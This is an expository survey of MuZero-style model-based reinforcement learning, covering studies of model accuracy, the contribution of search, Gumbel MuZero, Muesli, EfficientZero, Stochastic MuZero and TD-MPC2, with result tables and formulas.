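Full guarantees for this way of learning exist in at least one setting. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a classic engineering problem in which a hidden state changes linearly with the controller's input, plus random noise. The controller receives only noisy measurements of the state, and the cost at each step grows with the square of the state and the input. If the system is known, the standard optimal controller estimates the hidden state from past measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix.

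Tian and colleagues assumed an unknown system and learned its latent state only by predicting costs, much as MuZero learns from rewards and values. Their algorithm applies random inputs and records one long sequence of measurements, inputs and costs. It then finds a matrix that turns the recent history into a latent state whose squared length predicts the total cost over the next several steps. This prediction corresponds to MuZero's value prediction at the starting state.

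The algorithm learns the dynamics by predicting the same kind of total one step later, from the history and the current input. No loss at this stage compares the predicted next state with a real one. The algorithm then computes the best controller for the learned model.

They proved that with high probability, the controller's average cost exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of steps in the data. The bound holds once $T$ is above a minimum that depends on the size of the system.

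The analysis also revealed a flaw in learning from one-step predictions. A cost that depends only on the length of a vector doesn't change when the vector rotates, so the encoder and the dynamics can end up using different coordinates. For example, if the latent state has two numbers and each step multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, a learned dynamics function might do the same and then rotate the result by 90 degrees.

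| | Start | After one step | Cost | After two steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.81 | (0.81, 0) | 0.656 |
| Dynamics with an extra rotation | (1, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.81 | (−0.09, 0) | 0.008 |

The predicted one-step cost is exactly right, but the two-step cost is about 80 times too small. Tian and colleagues fix this with one more regression, which works like a consistency loss. It finds the matrix that best maps the predicted next latent state onto the one computed from the real next measurements. MuZero instead predicts several steps ahead, which would expose the error in the table at the second step. Tian and colleagues' proof doesn't cover multi-step prediction, because it involves high powers of the transition matrix, which are hard to analyse.

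Learning from costs also takes more data than learning to predict the measurements. Each step provides a single cost, which is a quadratic function of the history. If the history contains 60 numbers, that function has 1,830 coefficients, while a linear prediction of one measurement has 60. As the data grow, the error shrinks at the same rate as with standard methods, but it depends more heavily on the size of the system.

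The setting avoids two of the difficulties that MuZero faces. Tian and colleagues assume that every part of the hidden state eventually affects the cost, so the state has no irrelevant parts. They also collect their data with random inputs that push the system in every direction, whereas MuZero uses a policy that increasingly repeats its most probable moves.

### Accuracy on the agent's own moves

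He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured what that does to the model. They trained MuZero on three deterministic tasks: Cart Pole, the Atari game Breakout, and Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Because results vary by chance, they trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, and saved every agent's network at several stages of training.

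Their measure compares the discounted rewards that a sequence of actions earns from a given state with the rewards that the model predicts. They began with the easiest case, in which the actions came from the agent's own search, as the training data had. They simulated no further ahead than the model had in training, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

The error was close to zero for the shortest sequences and grew steadily with the number of steps in all three tasks. A fully value-equivalent model would have no error at any length, so MuZero's models are not value-equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

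The measure is somewhat stricter than the definition, because it counts only the rewards within the sequence and ignores the value of the final state. The earlier model of day and night, which had the right long-run values but the wrong reward at every step, would fail this test. But MuZero's loss also trains each predicted reward to match the real one, so a gap in the rewards still means that training fell short of its objective.

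*Demystifying MuZero Planning* looked further ahead and reached a similar conclusion with different games. It tested MuZero with an added decoder on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder had little effect on playing strength in most of the games. In Pong, for example, the average score was 19.7 with the decoder and 20.1 without it.

The researchers had the dynamics function simulate whole games from the first position, using the players' actual moves. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones, although some stones became blurred after 20 steps. In the Atari games, predictions five steps ahead stayed close, but simulations of the whole game drifted from the real one. The ball in Pong and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man became blurred or disappeared.

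One proposed explanation for the drift is that the models train on only five steps at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the board-game models also trained on five steps. The other proposed explanation is that Atari screens are more complicated.

A value-equivalent model can still produce a blurred picture, so the researchers also compared the policies and values that the network computed from simulated latent states with those it computed from real positions. These mostly diverged too. The comparison tests whether the network's predictions are consistent with each other, and both values could be wrong. The researchers trained the Atari models with a consistency loss, so an ordinary MuZero may have larger errors.

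### Accuracy on unfamiliar moves

A planner has to evaluate moves that the agent would not normally make. To test how well the models do this, He and colleagues had them evaluate every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 sequences for each state, since the game has two actions) and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them.

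The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three tasks, and this pattern seemed to get stronger with training. He and colleagues suggest that this is because a well-trained agent varies its moves less, so its data contain fewer alternatives. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* also reports larger errors for positions from the start of training, which the final agent no longer reached.

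No sensible policy would choose most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Every model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later.

This matters for planning because an early model that undervalues a better policy gives the agent no reason to choose it, however deep the search. The agent then has to improve through small changes that keep it close to the data the model was trained on, while collecting new data. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where He and colleagues think five steps may be too few for good and bad policies to earn visibly different rewards.

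### Searching without the policy prior

They then measured how much a search could gain from the learned model. To isolate the model's contribution, they scored each new state by playing random moves inside the model instead of using the value network. They ran the search with MuZero's trained policy prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising at the start, then repeated both searches with the true simulator for comparison.

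| Task | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, far worse than with the true simulator | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but never beats the policy network alone |

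Even where search with the trained prior helped, it gained much less than the same search with the true simulator, so both the model's errors and the limited number of simulations reduced the gain.

With a perfect simulator, a prior mainly saves time, because a long enough search will find the good moves anyway. With the learned model, the prior also seems to protect the search from the model's errors. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt search with the learned model more than search with the simulator, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap.

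He and colleagues checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the trained prior, the search stayed closer to the moves to which the policy network gave high probability, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. The prior and the model learn from the same games, so moves with a high prior probability tend to be ones the model was trained on.

Based on these findings, He and colleagues conjecture that MuZero plays so well with such a limited model because the dynamics function may mainly make the value and policy networks more powerful. A network that computes a few simulated steps before it outputs a value can represent more complicated functions than one that maps a position directly to a value. TreeQN, which has a search tree built into its network, may benefit in the same way. On this view, MuZero's model is closer to extra layers in a model-free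 network than to a simulator, and the prior keeps the search close to actions the policy already favors.

The experiments support this conjecture better on the model's limits than on its benefits, because He et al. did not test whether a network of similar size trained without a model would do as well.

Their search test was also harder than MuZero's normal use of its model. In Lunar Lander the simulated paths could run to 128 steps, though the model had trained on only ten, and in Breakout they could run to 32 steps after training on five. When the agents searched in MuZero's normal way, with the value network scoring each new state, they did much better throughout training than their policy networks did alone. The value network may account for part of that gain.

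The tasks were small, deterministic and fully visible to the agent, and the sequences were kept short to limit computation. He and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to successors of MuZero that add other training signals. They expect that models also trained to reconstruct observations, or to match the latent states of real next positions, might generalise better when data are scarce.

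## How much of MuZero's strength comes from planning?

Planning can help MuZero in three ways. During a game, the search may find a better move than the policy network would choose. During training, the policy network learns from the search policy, so better search gives it better targets. Learning to predict several steps ahead may also improve the latent state, which would help even an agent that never searched. MuZero's headline scores combine all three effects, and researchers have separated them by removing search from one role at a time.

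### Searching longer at play time

Schrittwieser and colleagues first varied how long a fully trained MuZero searched before each move. In Go, it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, even when its searches were 100 times as long as those it had trained on.

In Atari, by contrast, the average score across the 57 games rose only slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which means playing the policy network's own choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model is less accurate than the Go model, and that by the end of training the policy network had already learned most of what it could from the search.

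Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind tested both explanations in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They took trained MuZero agents for seven tasks, including two Atari games, and let them search with the true simulator instead of the learned model. If model errors were the main obstacle, this should have raised scores a lot, but the median gain was only about 2 percentage points, even with 625 simulations per move. Ms. Pac-Man was the exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator also contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. With the learned model, using 625 simulations instead of the usual number lowered scores by about 5 points.

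A better model would therefore have added little at play time for most of these tasks. The policy network was hard to beat in Breakout too, as He and colleagues found.

### Taking search out of training

A network that plays well without search may still have needed search to learn. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this on Ms. Pac-Man by replacing MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, the model-free rule that R2D2 uses, and removing the search. With the same network size and amount of training, this version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was much lower than MuZero's. They conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which are noisy and biased. The experiment can't confirm this because it also removed the multi-step predictions that shape MuZero's latent state.

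Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero more gradually and tested the effects on eight tasks. Five were games: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero; Minipacman, a toy maze game; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that a wrong push can make unsolvable; and Go on a 9 × 9 board. In the other three, which were simulated control tasks, the agent had to make a cheetah run, make a humanoid stand, and swing up a two-jointed pendulum called Acrobot, where it earned a reward only near the goal.

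The simplest variant, One-Step, looks only one move ahead to compute its training targets and always plays the policy network's move. It also trains its model to predict one step ahead, while the other variants train theirs to predict five. The other variants add full tree search for computing the targets, for choosing moves in the practice games, or for both. None of these variants uses search in the final test. The table shows their scores on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero, which also searches during the test.

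| Task | Search for practice moves only | Search for targets only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

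One-Step had a median of 46.7. Search during training therefore accounts for most of the gap between One-Step and the full MuZero, and search during the test adds only the last 10 points. Better practice moves help because they lead to more useful positions for the agent to learn from. In Sokoban, however, an agent with good practice moves but without good targets solved nothing.

Those variants also trained their models on longer sequences, which may explain part of their improvement over One-Step. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of search.

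The medians also obscure that search at play time was essential in Go and Acrobot. MuZero won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, but only 40% when it didn't search. Its Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203 without search. In Sokoban, it solved 97% of the puzzles with search and still solved 85% without it.

MuZero's latent state doesn't have to describe the screen. To check whether this affected their results, Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss on five of the tasks and repeated the main comparisons. The agents usually started to improve sooner, and the Acrobot agent that used search only for its targets now earned some reward, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

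### How deep the search has to be

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the search during training and measured how well the resulting policy network played on its own. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, most consistently in Go, where the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96. Even in Go and Sokoban, though, agents trained with trees only two moves deep performed reasonably well. Deeper search made the agent worse in Minipacman, where the correlation was −0.88.

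They also simplified the search by applying MuZero's selection formula only to the first move and sampling all later moves from the policy prior, so the search no longer balanced promising moves against untried ones deeper in the tree. This change lowered the score only in Go. In the other environments, it was enough to try different first moves and play each one out roughly as the policy would.

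The number of simulations mattered more than the depth. More simulations generally gave better policies, though too many made them worse in several tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well in some settings. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that ordinary MuZero learned an effective Ms. Pac-Man policy from six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible moves, though it performed much better with more.

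### New mazes

Planning might also help an agent in situations it hasn't trained on. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then testing them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that scores dropped sharply.

Search with the true simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new kind of maze, and fell again at 3,125 simulations. The simulator's predictions were right, so the remaining errors came from the value function and the policy prior, which had learned from other mazes.

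A further experiment replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores fell sharply even with the true simulator, which shows how much the search depends on the prior. In Sokoban, an agent that used five simulations to try each of the five possible moves once, then chose the move with the highest estimated value, played much worse than the policy network alone. The value function had learned from positions that the policy reaches, so it made large errors about positions that follow unlikely moves. Planning alone therefore couldn't make these agents generalise, because it depended on networks that hadn't generalised.

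### Search as a cautious policy update

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why such a small search gives good targets. It showed that MuZero's search approximates regularised policy optimisation, a kind of update that model-free methods already use. This update looks for a policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty limits the harm from errors in the value estimates.

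To see the connection, let $n$ be the total number of visits, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, and $\hat\pi(a) = (1+N(a))/(|\mathcal A|+n)$ the share of visits that action $a$ has received, with one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. MuZero's selection score then becomes

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat\pi(a)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lambda = \frac{C(n)\sqrt{n}}{|\mathcal A| + n}$$

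Grill and colleagues proved that choosing the action with the highest score moves the visit shares towards the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, y)\Big]$$

where $y$ ranges over all policies. The sum rewards actions with high values, and the Kullback-Leibler term penalises distance from the prior $P$. In a long search, $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so the result depends more on the values and less on the prior. The solution has a simple form, $\bar\pi(a) = \lambda P(a)/(\alpha - Q(a))$, where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

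In the earlier search example, with 30 visits to action A and 10 to action B, $\lambda$ is 0.168 and $\alpha$ is 0.725.

| Action | Average value | Prior | Share of visits | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 66% | 68% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 23% | 30% |
| Each of the five others | 0 | 0.02 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

B has received too few visits compared with the exact solution, and the search visits B next. The proof shows that the search never picks an action whose share of visits is already above its target. If the target stayed fixed, the gap between any action's share and its target would be at most $(|\mathcal A|-1)/(|\mathcal A|+n)$. With Atari's 18 actions, this limit is 0.74 after 5 simulations and 0.25 after 50.

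So visit counts are a poor target when the search is short. They are also slow to reflect new information. Suppose the last few simulations through B find a strong reply and raise its average value to 0.7. The exact solution immediately gives B 59%, while the visit counts behind MuZero's training target still give it 25%.

Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. They used it as the training target and to choose moves, both real ones and those inside the tree. On Ms. Pac-Man with 5 simulations per move, the new version learned faster and reached a much higher score than the original, mostly because of the better training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two performed similarly. The small gain that remained at 50 came from using the exact solution inside the tree, where deeper positions still had few visits. On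 the cheetah task, the new version was again better with few simulations, and with 50 it reached the same final score sooner.

### Learning from two simulations

Even with better use of the values, a short search may not improve the policy, because it may try the wrong actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling from it has an expected value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions finds that both are worth 0 and picks one of them, so the agent would have done better without searching.

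Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, chooses the actions to try at random but in a controlled way:

1. It draws a random number $g(a)$ for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior probability. The action with the highest sum is then an exact random draw from the prior, and the top $n$ sums give $n$ different actions.
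2. It simulates those $n$ actions to estimate their values $q(a)$.
3. It adds an increasing function of the value, $\sigma(q(a))$, to each of the same sums, and plays the action with the highest total.

Without the added value, step 3 would pick the random draw from the prior, and the agent would on average do exactly as well as its policy network. If the values are correct, adding them can change the choice only to an action worth at least as much, so the expected result can't be worse than the policy network's. In the example, the third action is one of the two sampled 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ gives the values enough weight, the agent picks it every time it appears, and the agent's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

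When Gumbel MuZero has more simulations than actions to try, it divides the simulations into rounds and drops the worse half of the actions after each round. With 16 actions and 200 simulations, it runs four rounds of about 50.

The training target needed a similar fix. Visit counts give zero probability to any action the search didn't try, so training makes that action less likely even though the search never evaluated it. Gumbel MuZero instead assigns untried actions the policy's estimated average value. Suppose the search has tried the first and third actions in the example. Visit counts would give a target of 50%, 0% and 50%. With the simplest choice of $\sigma$, which adds the value unchanged, the new target is 35%, 26% and 39%.

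Danihelka and colleagues compared MuZero and Gumbel MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, using between 2 and 200 simulations per move in training. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. On the full-size Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an improvement guarantee like Gumbel MuZero's is unusual among versions of Monte Carlo tree search, most of which are heuristics.

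The method also works in a game with chance events. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined it with a stochastic version of MuZero, and the program learned well with 2 simulations per move. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same search for continuous actions. According to that paper, the guarantee assumes reliable value estimates. A learned model can't ensure these, especially for moves the agent rarely makes.

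With two simulations per move, the search does little more than compare a couple of immediate actions, yet the agents still learned. Danihelka and colleagues gave the Go agents trained this way 800 simulations per move when measuring their strength, so the results show that learning needs little search, while playing well may need more. *MiniZero* (2023) adds that more simulations in training can still help Gumbel agents where deeper lookahead matters. It proposes using 2 simulations per move at the start of training and up to 200 at the end, with the same total computation.

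### Muesli, a learned model without a tree

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) removed the tree search. Its agent trains a model much like MuZero's, which predicts rewards, values and policies five steps ahead. When it plays, it samples a move directly from its policy network, so it acts about as fast as a model-free agent.

Muesli uses the model only in training. The model shares its encoder with the policy network, so learning to predict the future also shapes the latent state that the policy relies on. The model also estimates the value of each action by looking one step ahead, as the predicted reward plus the discounted predicted value. Subtracting the value of the current state gives the action's advantage, and Muesli divides this by its typical size so that the same settings work in every game. The policy target is then

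$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(\text{advantage}(a), -1, 1)\big)$$

This is another regularised update. Clipping the advantage between −1 and 1 stops the target from shifting more than 46% of the probability, however wrong the value estimate is. The full loss combines this target with an ordinary policy-gradient term, which makes actions more likely when the real rewards after them are better than expected.

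On 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game, Muesli reached a median human-normalised score of 1,041% and MuZero reached 1,047%. The two used very similar networks and the same proportion of replayed data. Each score had a standard error of 40 points, from only two runs, so the scores are effectively equal.

In experiments with a smaller network, Muesli beat an agent that used tree search for both acting and learning. Limiting the search depth improved that agent's performance. This suggests that the smaller model wasn't accurate enough for deep search, which is consistent with compounding error.

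The most direct evidence that the model improves the latent state comes from changing how the model trains. Muesli never looks more than one step ahead, but its score fell when Hessel and colleagues trained the model on only one step. The score fell further when they trained the model on five steps without predicting policies. The longer predictions must have helped in some way other than lookahead, most likely by teaching the shared encoder what matters in the game.

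The policy update also mattered. Hessel and colleagues gave a MuZero-like model to several other agents, including PPO, and tuned each one separately. All scored substantially lower than Muesli, so a good latent state alone was not enough either.

In 9 × 9 Go, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi after learning only from self-play. Hessel and colleagues believe it was the first program to do so without deep search, but a MuZero-style agent with 150 simulations per move was stronger. Adding tree search to the trained Muesli during play, but not during training, closed part of the gap. The rest of the gap presumably came from the better targets and practice games that search gives during training.

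### Which tasks needed planning

On Atari, the evidence mostly suggests that MuZero did so well because of better targets and a better latent state. The trained policy network plays nearly as well as the full program, longer searches add almost nothing, and Muesli gets the same median score without tree search. This explanation also fits Cheetah and Humanoid, where scores fell by only about 5% and 12% when the agent stopped searching at play time. Deep search may still help on individual games, as it did during training on Ms. Pac-Man.

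Results in Go support the other reading, that planning itself closed the gap. Strength keeps rising with search time, deeper trees produce better policies, and agents that search during play beat agents that don't. Search is needed mainly to produce training targets in Sokoban, where one wrong push can ruin a puzzle many moves later, and mainly to choose actions in Acrobot. Nobody in these studies trained a program without tree search on full-size Go, chess or shogi, the games in which model-free methods had been furthest behind.

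The two readings also overlap. MuZero's better targets come from its search, and even Muesli's one-step lookahead is planning in the broad sense, because it uses a model to evaluate actions the agent hasn't taken. Muesli therefore shows that an agent can match MuZero on Atari without deep planning, but not that it can do so without a model. Hessel and colleagues did not test their update in an equally large network without a model. The closest comparison is between MuZero and MEME, a later model-free agent, and the results are mixed.

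Hamrick and colleagues found that only two of their eight tasks gained much from search at play time. They suggest that many popular benchmarks don't require sophisticated reasoning, even some that seem to. If so, Atari scores are weak evidence of how much planning would help on tasks that do require such reasoning.

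## What does training a model on value alone give up, and what has been added?

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search policies, so it is never trained to predict most of what the agent sees. This did no visible harm in Go, because the program could play as many games against itself as it needed. It does hurt when experience is scarce, when outcomes depend on chance, or when the goal changes after training. Most remedies give the model some of the information that MuZero's training leaves out.

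### Two hours of play

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues tested their own implementation of MuZero with Reanalyze on the Atari 100k benchmark. Its median human-normalised score was 23%, compared with 42% for SPR, a model-free agent. They then made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero.

The most important change was a consistency loss, which pulls the latent state predicted by the dynamics function towards the one encoded from the real screen at each of the next five steps. MuZero does not require the two to match. The encoded screen gives the model at least a few hundred numbers to predict per step, while the reward gives it only one, which is often zero. The gradient flows only through the predicted side, because otherwise the network could bring the loss to zero by encoding every screen as the same vector.

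Ye and colleagues adapted this loss from self-predictive representations (SPR). SPR predicts future latent states only to improve the input to its Q-learning rule, not to plan. The essay *EfficientZero* describes the new agent as "MuZero plus SPR".

EfficientZero also uses a recurrent network to predict the running sum of rewards, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix, instead of predicting each reward separately. The search only needs these totals, and they can be easier to predict than the exact timing of each reward. In Pong, if the player stands still while the ball approaches, the ball will clearly get past, but the exact step is uncertain. Suppose the player loses the point on either the third or the fourth step, with equal probability. A network that predicts each reward separately can do no better than −0.5 for both steps, which is wrong both times, although the total after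 five steps is −1 either way. In a comparison on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, predicting each reward fitted the training data better, but the value prefix had a much smaller error on data held back from training.

The last change corrects value targets that contain rewards earned by an older policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues had accepted the resulting error, but it gets worse when an agent must reuse a small amount of data many times. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards for older data, then runs a new search from the state where it stops and uses that search's value in place of the later rewards. This doubles the computation needed to refresh the targets. In the game Up N Down, the correction lowered the average error of the targets for early data from 0.657 to 0.569.

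Ye and colleagues tested the full agent on all 26 games and then removed one change at a time.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 14% | 44% |
| MuZero | 23% | 56% |
| SPR (model-free) | 42% | 70% |
| EfficientZero | 116% | 190% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 34% | 88% |
| EfficientZero without the value prefix | 55% | 148% |
| EfficientZero without the corrected value targets | 84% | 148% |

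The scores for SimPLe are slightly higher than those in Kaiser and colleagues' final paper. EfficientZero was the first agent whose median score on this benchmark exceeded the human tester's. DQN had reached a median of 96% of the human tester's score on the same games, but with 500 times as much data.

Without the consistency loss, the value prefix and corrected targets together raised MuZero's median only from 23% to 34%. They helped much more with the loss. Ye and colleagues found that, with more data, the consistency loss still sped up learning, while the value prefix helped mainly early on and the corrected targets were unnecessary.

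The mean makes EfficientZero look stronger than it was in most games. It scored 406.5 in Breakout against the tester's 30.5, which accounts for 54 of the mean's 190 points. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. In Freeway it did no better than MuZero, and in Frostbite it scored 314 against SPR's 1,822.

### New levels

Extra losses also help an agent play levels it has never seen. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played new ones. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest.

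| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a MuZero-style model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with a reconstruction loss | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a consistency loss | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish the real future latent state from latent states from unrelated moments. The reconstruction loss helped least, even though it included a penalty for the worst pixel in each frame to keep the network from ignoring small objects.

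The increase from 0.36 to 0.45 is further evidence that learning a model improves the latent state even if the agent never plans with it. Most of these scores come from only three training runs, but the differences between them are large. MuZero with the contrastive loss needed only a third of the data to match the final score of MuZero without it.

The extra losses made almost no difference when the agents trained on only 10 levels, but they made a large difference when the agents trained on 100 or more. Atari games have a single fixed set of levels, so benchmarks like Atari can hide this benefit.

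Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the screen from MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder's training change those states. In the maze game Chaser, the latent state for the current step recorded the character's position precisely, but the model lost track of the position when predicting ahead. A model trained with the reconstruction loss kept track of it. The position matters for the reward, so MuZero's model had lost information relevant to the task. Anand and colleagues concluded that in complex environments, rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that the task depends on.

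### Chance events

MuZero's deterministic dynamics function can handle chance events over a single step, but it makes errors when the agent sees the outcome of a chance event before choosing its next action.

Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 7 or enter a room with a box. The box is equally likely to hold a prize worth 10 or a trap worth −10. Once inside, the agent can see what the box holds, and can open it or leave with nothing. A trained agent opens the box only when it holds the prize, so entering is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the agent should take the 7.

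In the agent's recorded games, however, opening the box always earned 10. The model therefore learns that entering and then opening earns 10, and a search along this path gives entering a value of nearly 10. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this kind of error to the hidden outcome, which affected both the recorded action and the reward.

The same paper reports that MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in random environments, partly because its search averages all the estimates along a path. The model correctly values entering at 5 before any further action. If later simulations all open the box, the average is 7.5 after two simulations and 9.5 after ten, so a short search makes a smaller error. The policy prior also helps when the prize is rare, because the agent has seldom opened the box and the search therefore seldom tries it.

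*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) addressed the problem with Stochastic MuZero, which divides each step into two. The agent's action first leads to an afterstate, the situation before any random event has occurred. A random outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state. In the puzzle game 2048, for example, the player slides numbered tiles across a grid, and the game then adds a new tile in a random empty square. The afterstate is the grid after the slide but before the new tile appears.

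| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, $h$ | Observations | Latent state |
| Prediction, $f$ | Latent state | Policy prior and value |
| Afterstate dynamics, $\phi$ | Latent state and action | Afterstate |
| Afterstate prediction, $\psi$ | Afterstate | Value, and a probability for each chance outcome |
| Dynamics, $g$ | Afterstate and chance outcome | Next latent state and reward |

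The program has no list of possible outcomes, so it has to learn one. Another network assigns each observed outcome to one of a fixed number of codes, and $\psi$ learns how likely each code is after a given afterstate. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) had already used discrete codes for this purpose.

As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains, the search tree then alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node the search picks an action, and at a chance node it samples an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. In the example with the box, the search would have separate branches for the prize and the trap. Opening the box would be worth 10 in the prize branch, and leaving would be best in the trap branch, so the search would value entering at about 5 and choose the safe 7.

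Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best previous results in 2048 and backgammon, and it played Go as well as the original MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* reports that it averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, about the same as other learning programs. According to a Synced news article (He, 2022), it clearly beat MuZero in environments with chance events and did at least as well as earlier methods that had a perfect simulator.

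Chance nodes make the search shallower for the same number of simulations, because each possible outcome adds a branch. MuZero's loss is also biased for stochastic models, as the work on calibration showed.

### Continuous actions

MuZero's tree search needs a list of actions, but a robot's joint can apply any force within a range. Ye and colleagues applied EfficientZero to three simple control tasks by limiting each joint to five settings. Given only images, it did about as well as SAC with access to the true state on one task and better on the other two. The method does not extend to complicated bodies, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints. A simulated dog in the same family of tasks has 38 numbers to set at each step, which would give $5^{38}$ combinations, about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

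Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, replaced the tree with a search over sampled sequences of actions, much like PlaNet's. Their agent learns an encoder, a latent dynamics function, a reward function, a value function and a policy, and it has no decoder. The first four train together on short stretches of recorded experience:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{3} 0.5^{\,t}\Big[\, 20\,\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - h(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 \;+\; 0.1\,\ell(\hat r_t, r_t) \;+\; 0.1\,\ell(\hat q_t, q_t) \Big]$$

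The first term is a consistency loss between the predicted latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the encoding of the real next state, with no gradient through the encoding. The other terms compare the predicted reward and value with their targets, using cross-entropy $\ell$ over 101 output bins, much as MuZero does in Atari. The value target $q_t$ is the real reward plus the discounted value of the next latent state. The factor $0.5^{\,t}$ gives less weight to predictions further ahead. The losses are on different scales, so the weights of 20 and 0.1 don't show which loss matters most.

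To choose an action, TD-MPC2 samples 512 three-action sequences, 24 of them from its policy. It scores each by the predicted rewards plus the value at its end, computes a weighted average that favours the best 64, and samples again around that average. After six rounds it takes the first action and replans from the next state, starting from the old plan. This requires about 9,200 simulated steps per decision, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. TD-MPC2 uses a value function, which PlaNet lacked, to estimate the rewards after the third step.

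TD-MPC2's policy learns to choose actions with a high predicted value while staying somewhat random, instead of learning from the search results as MuZero's policy does.

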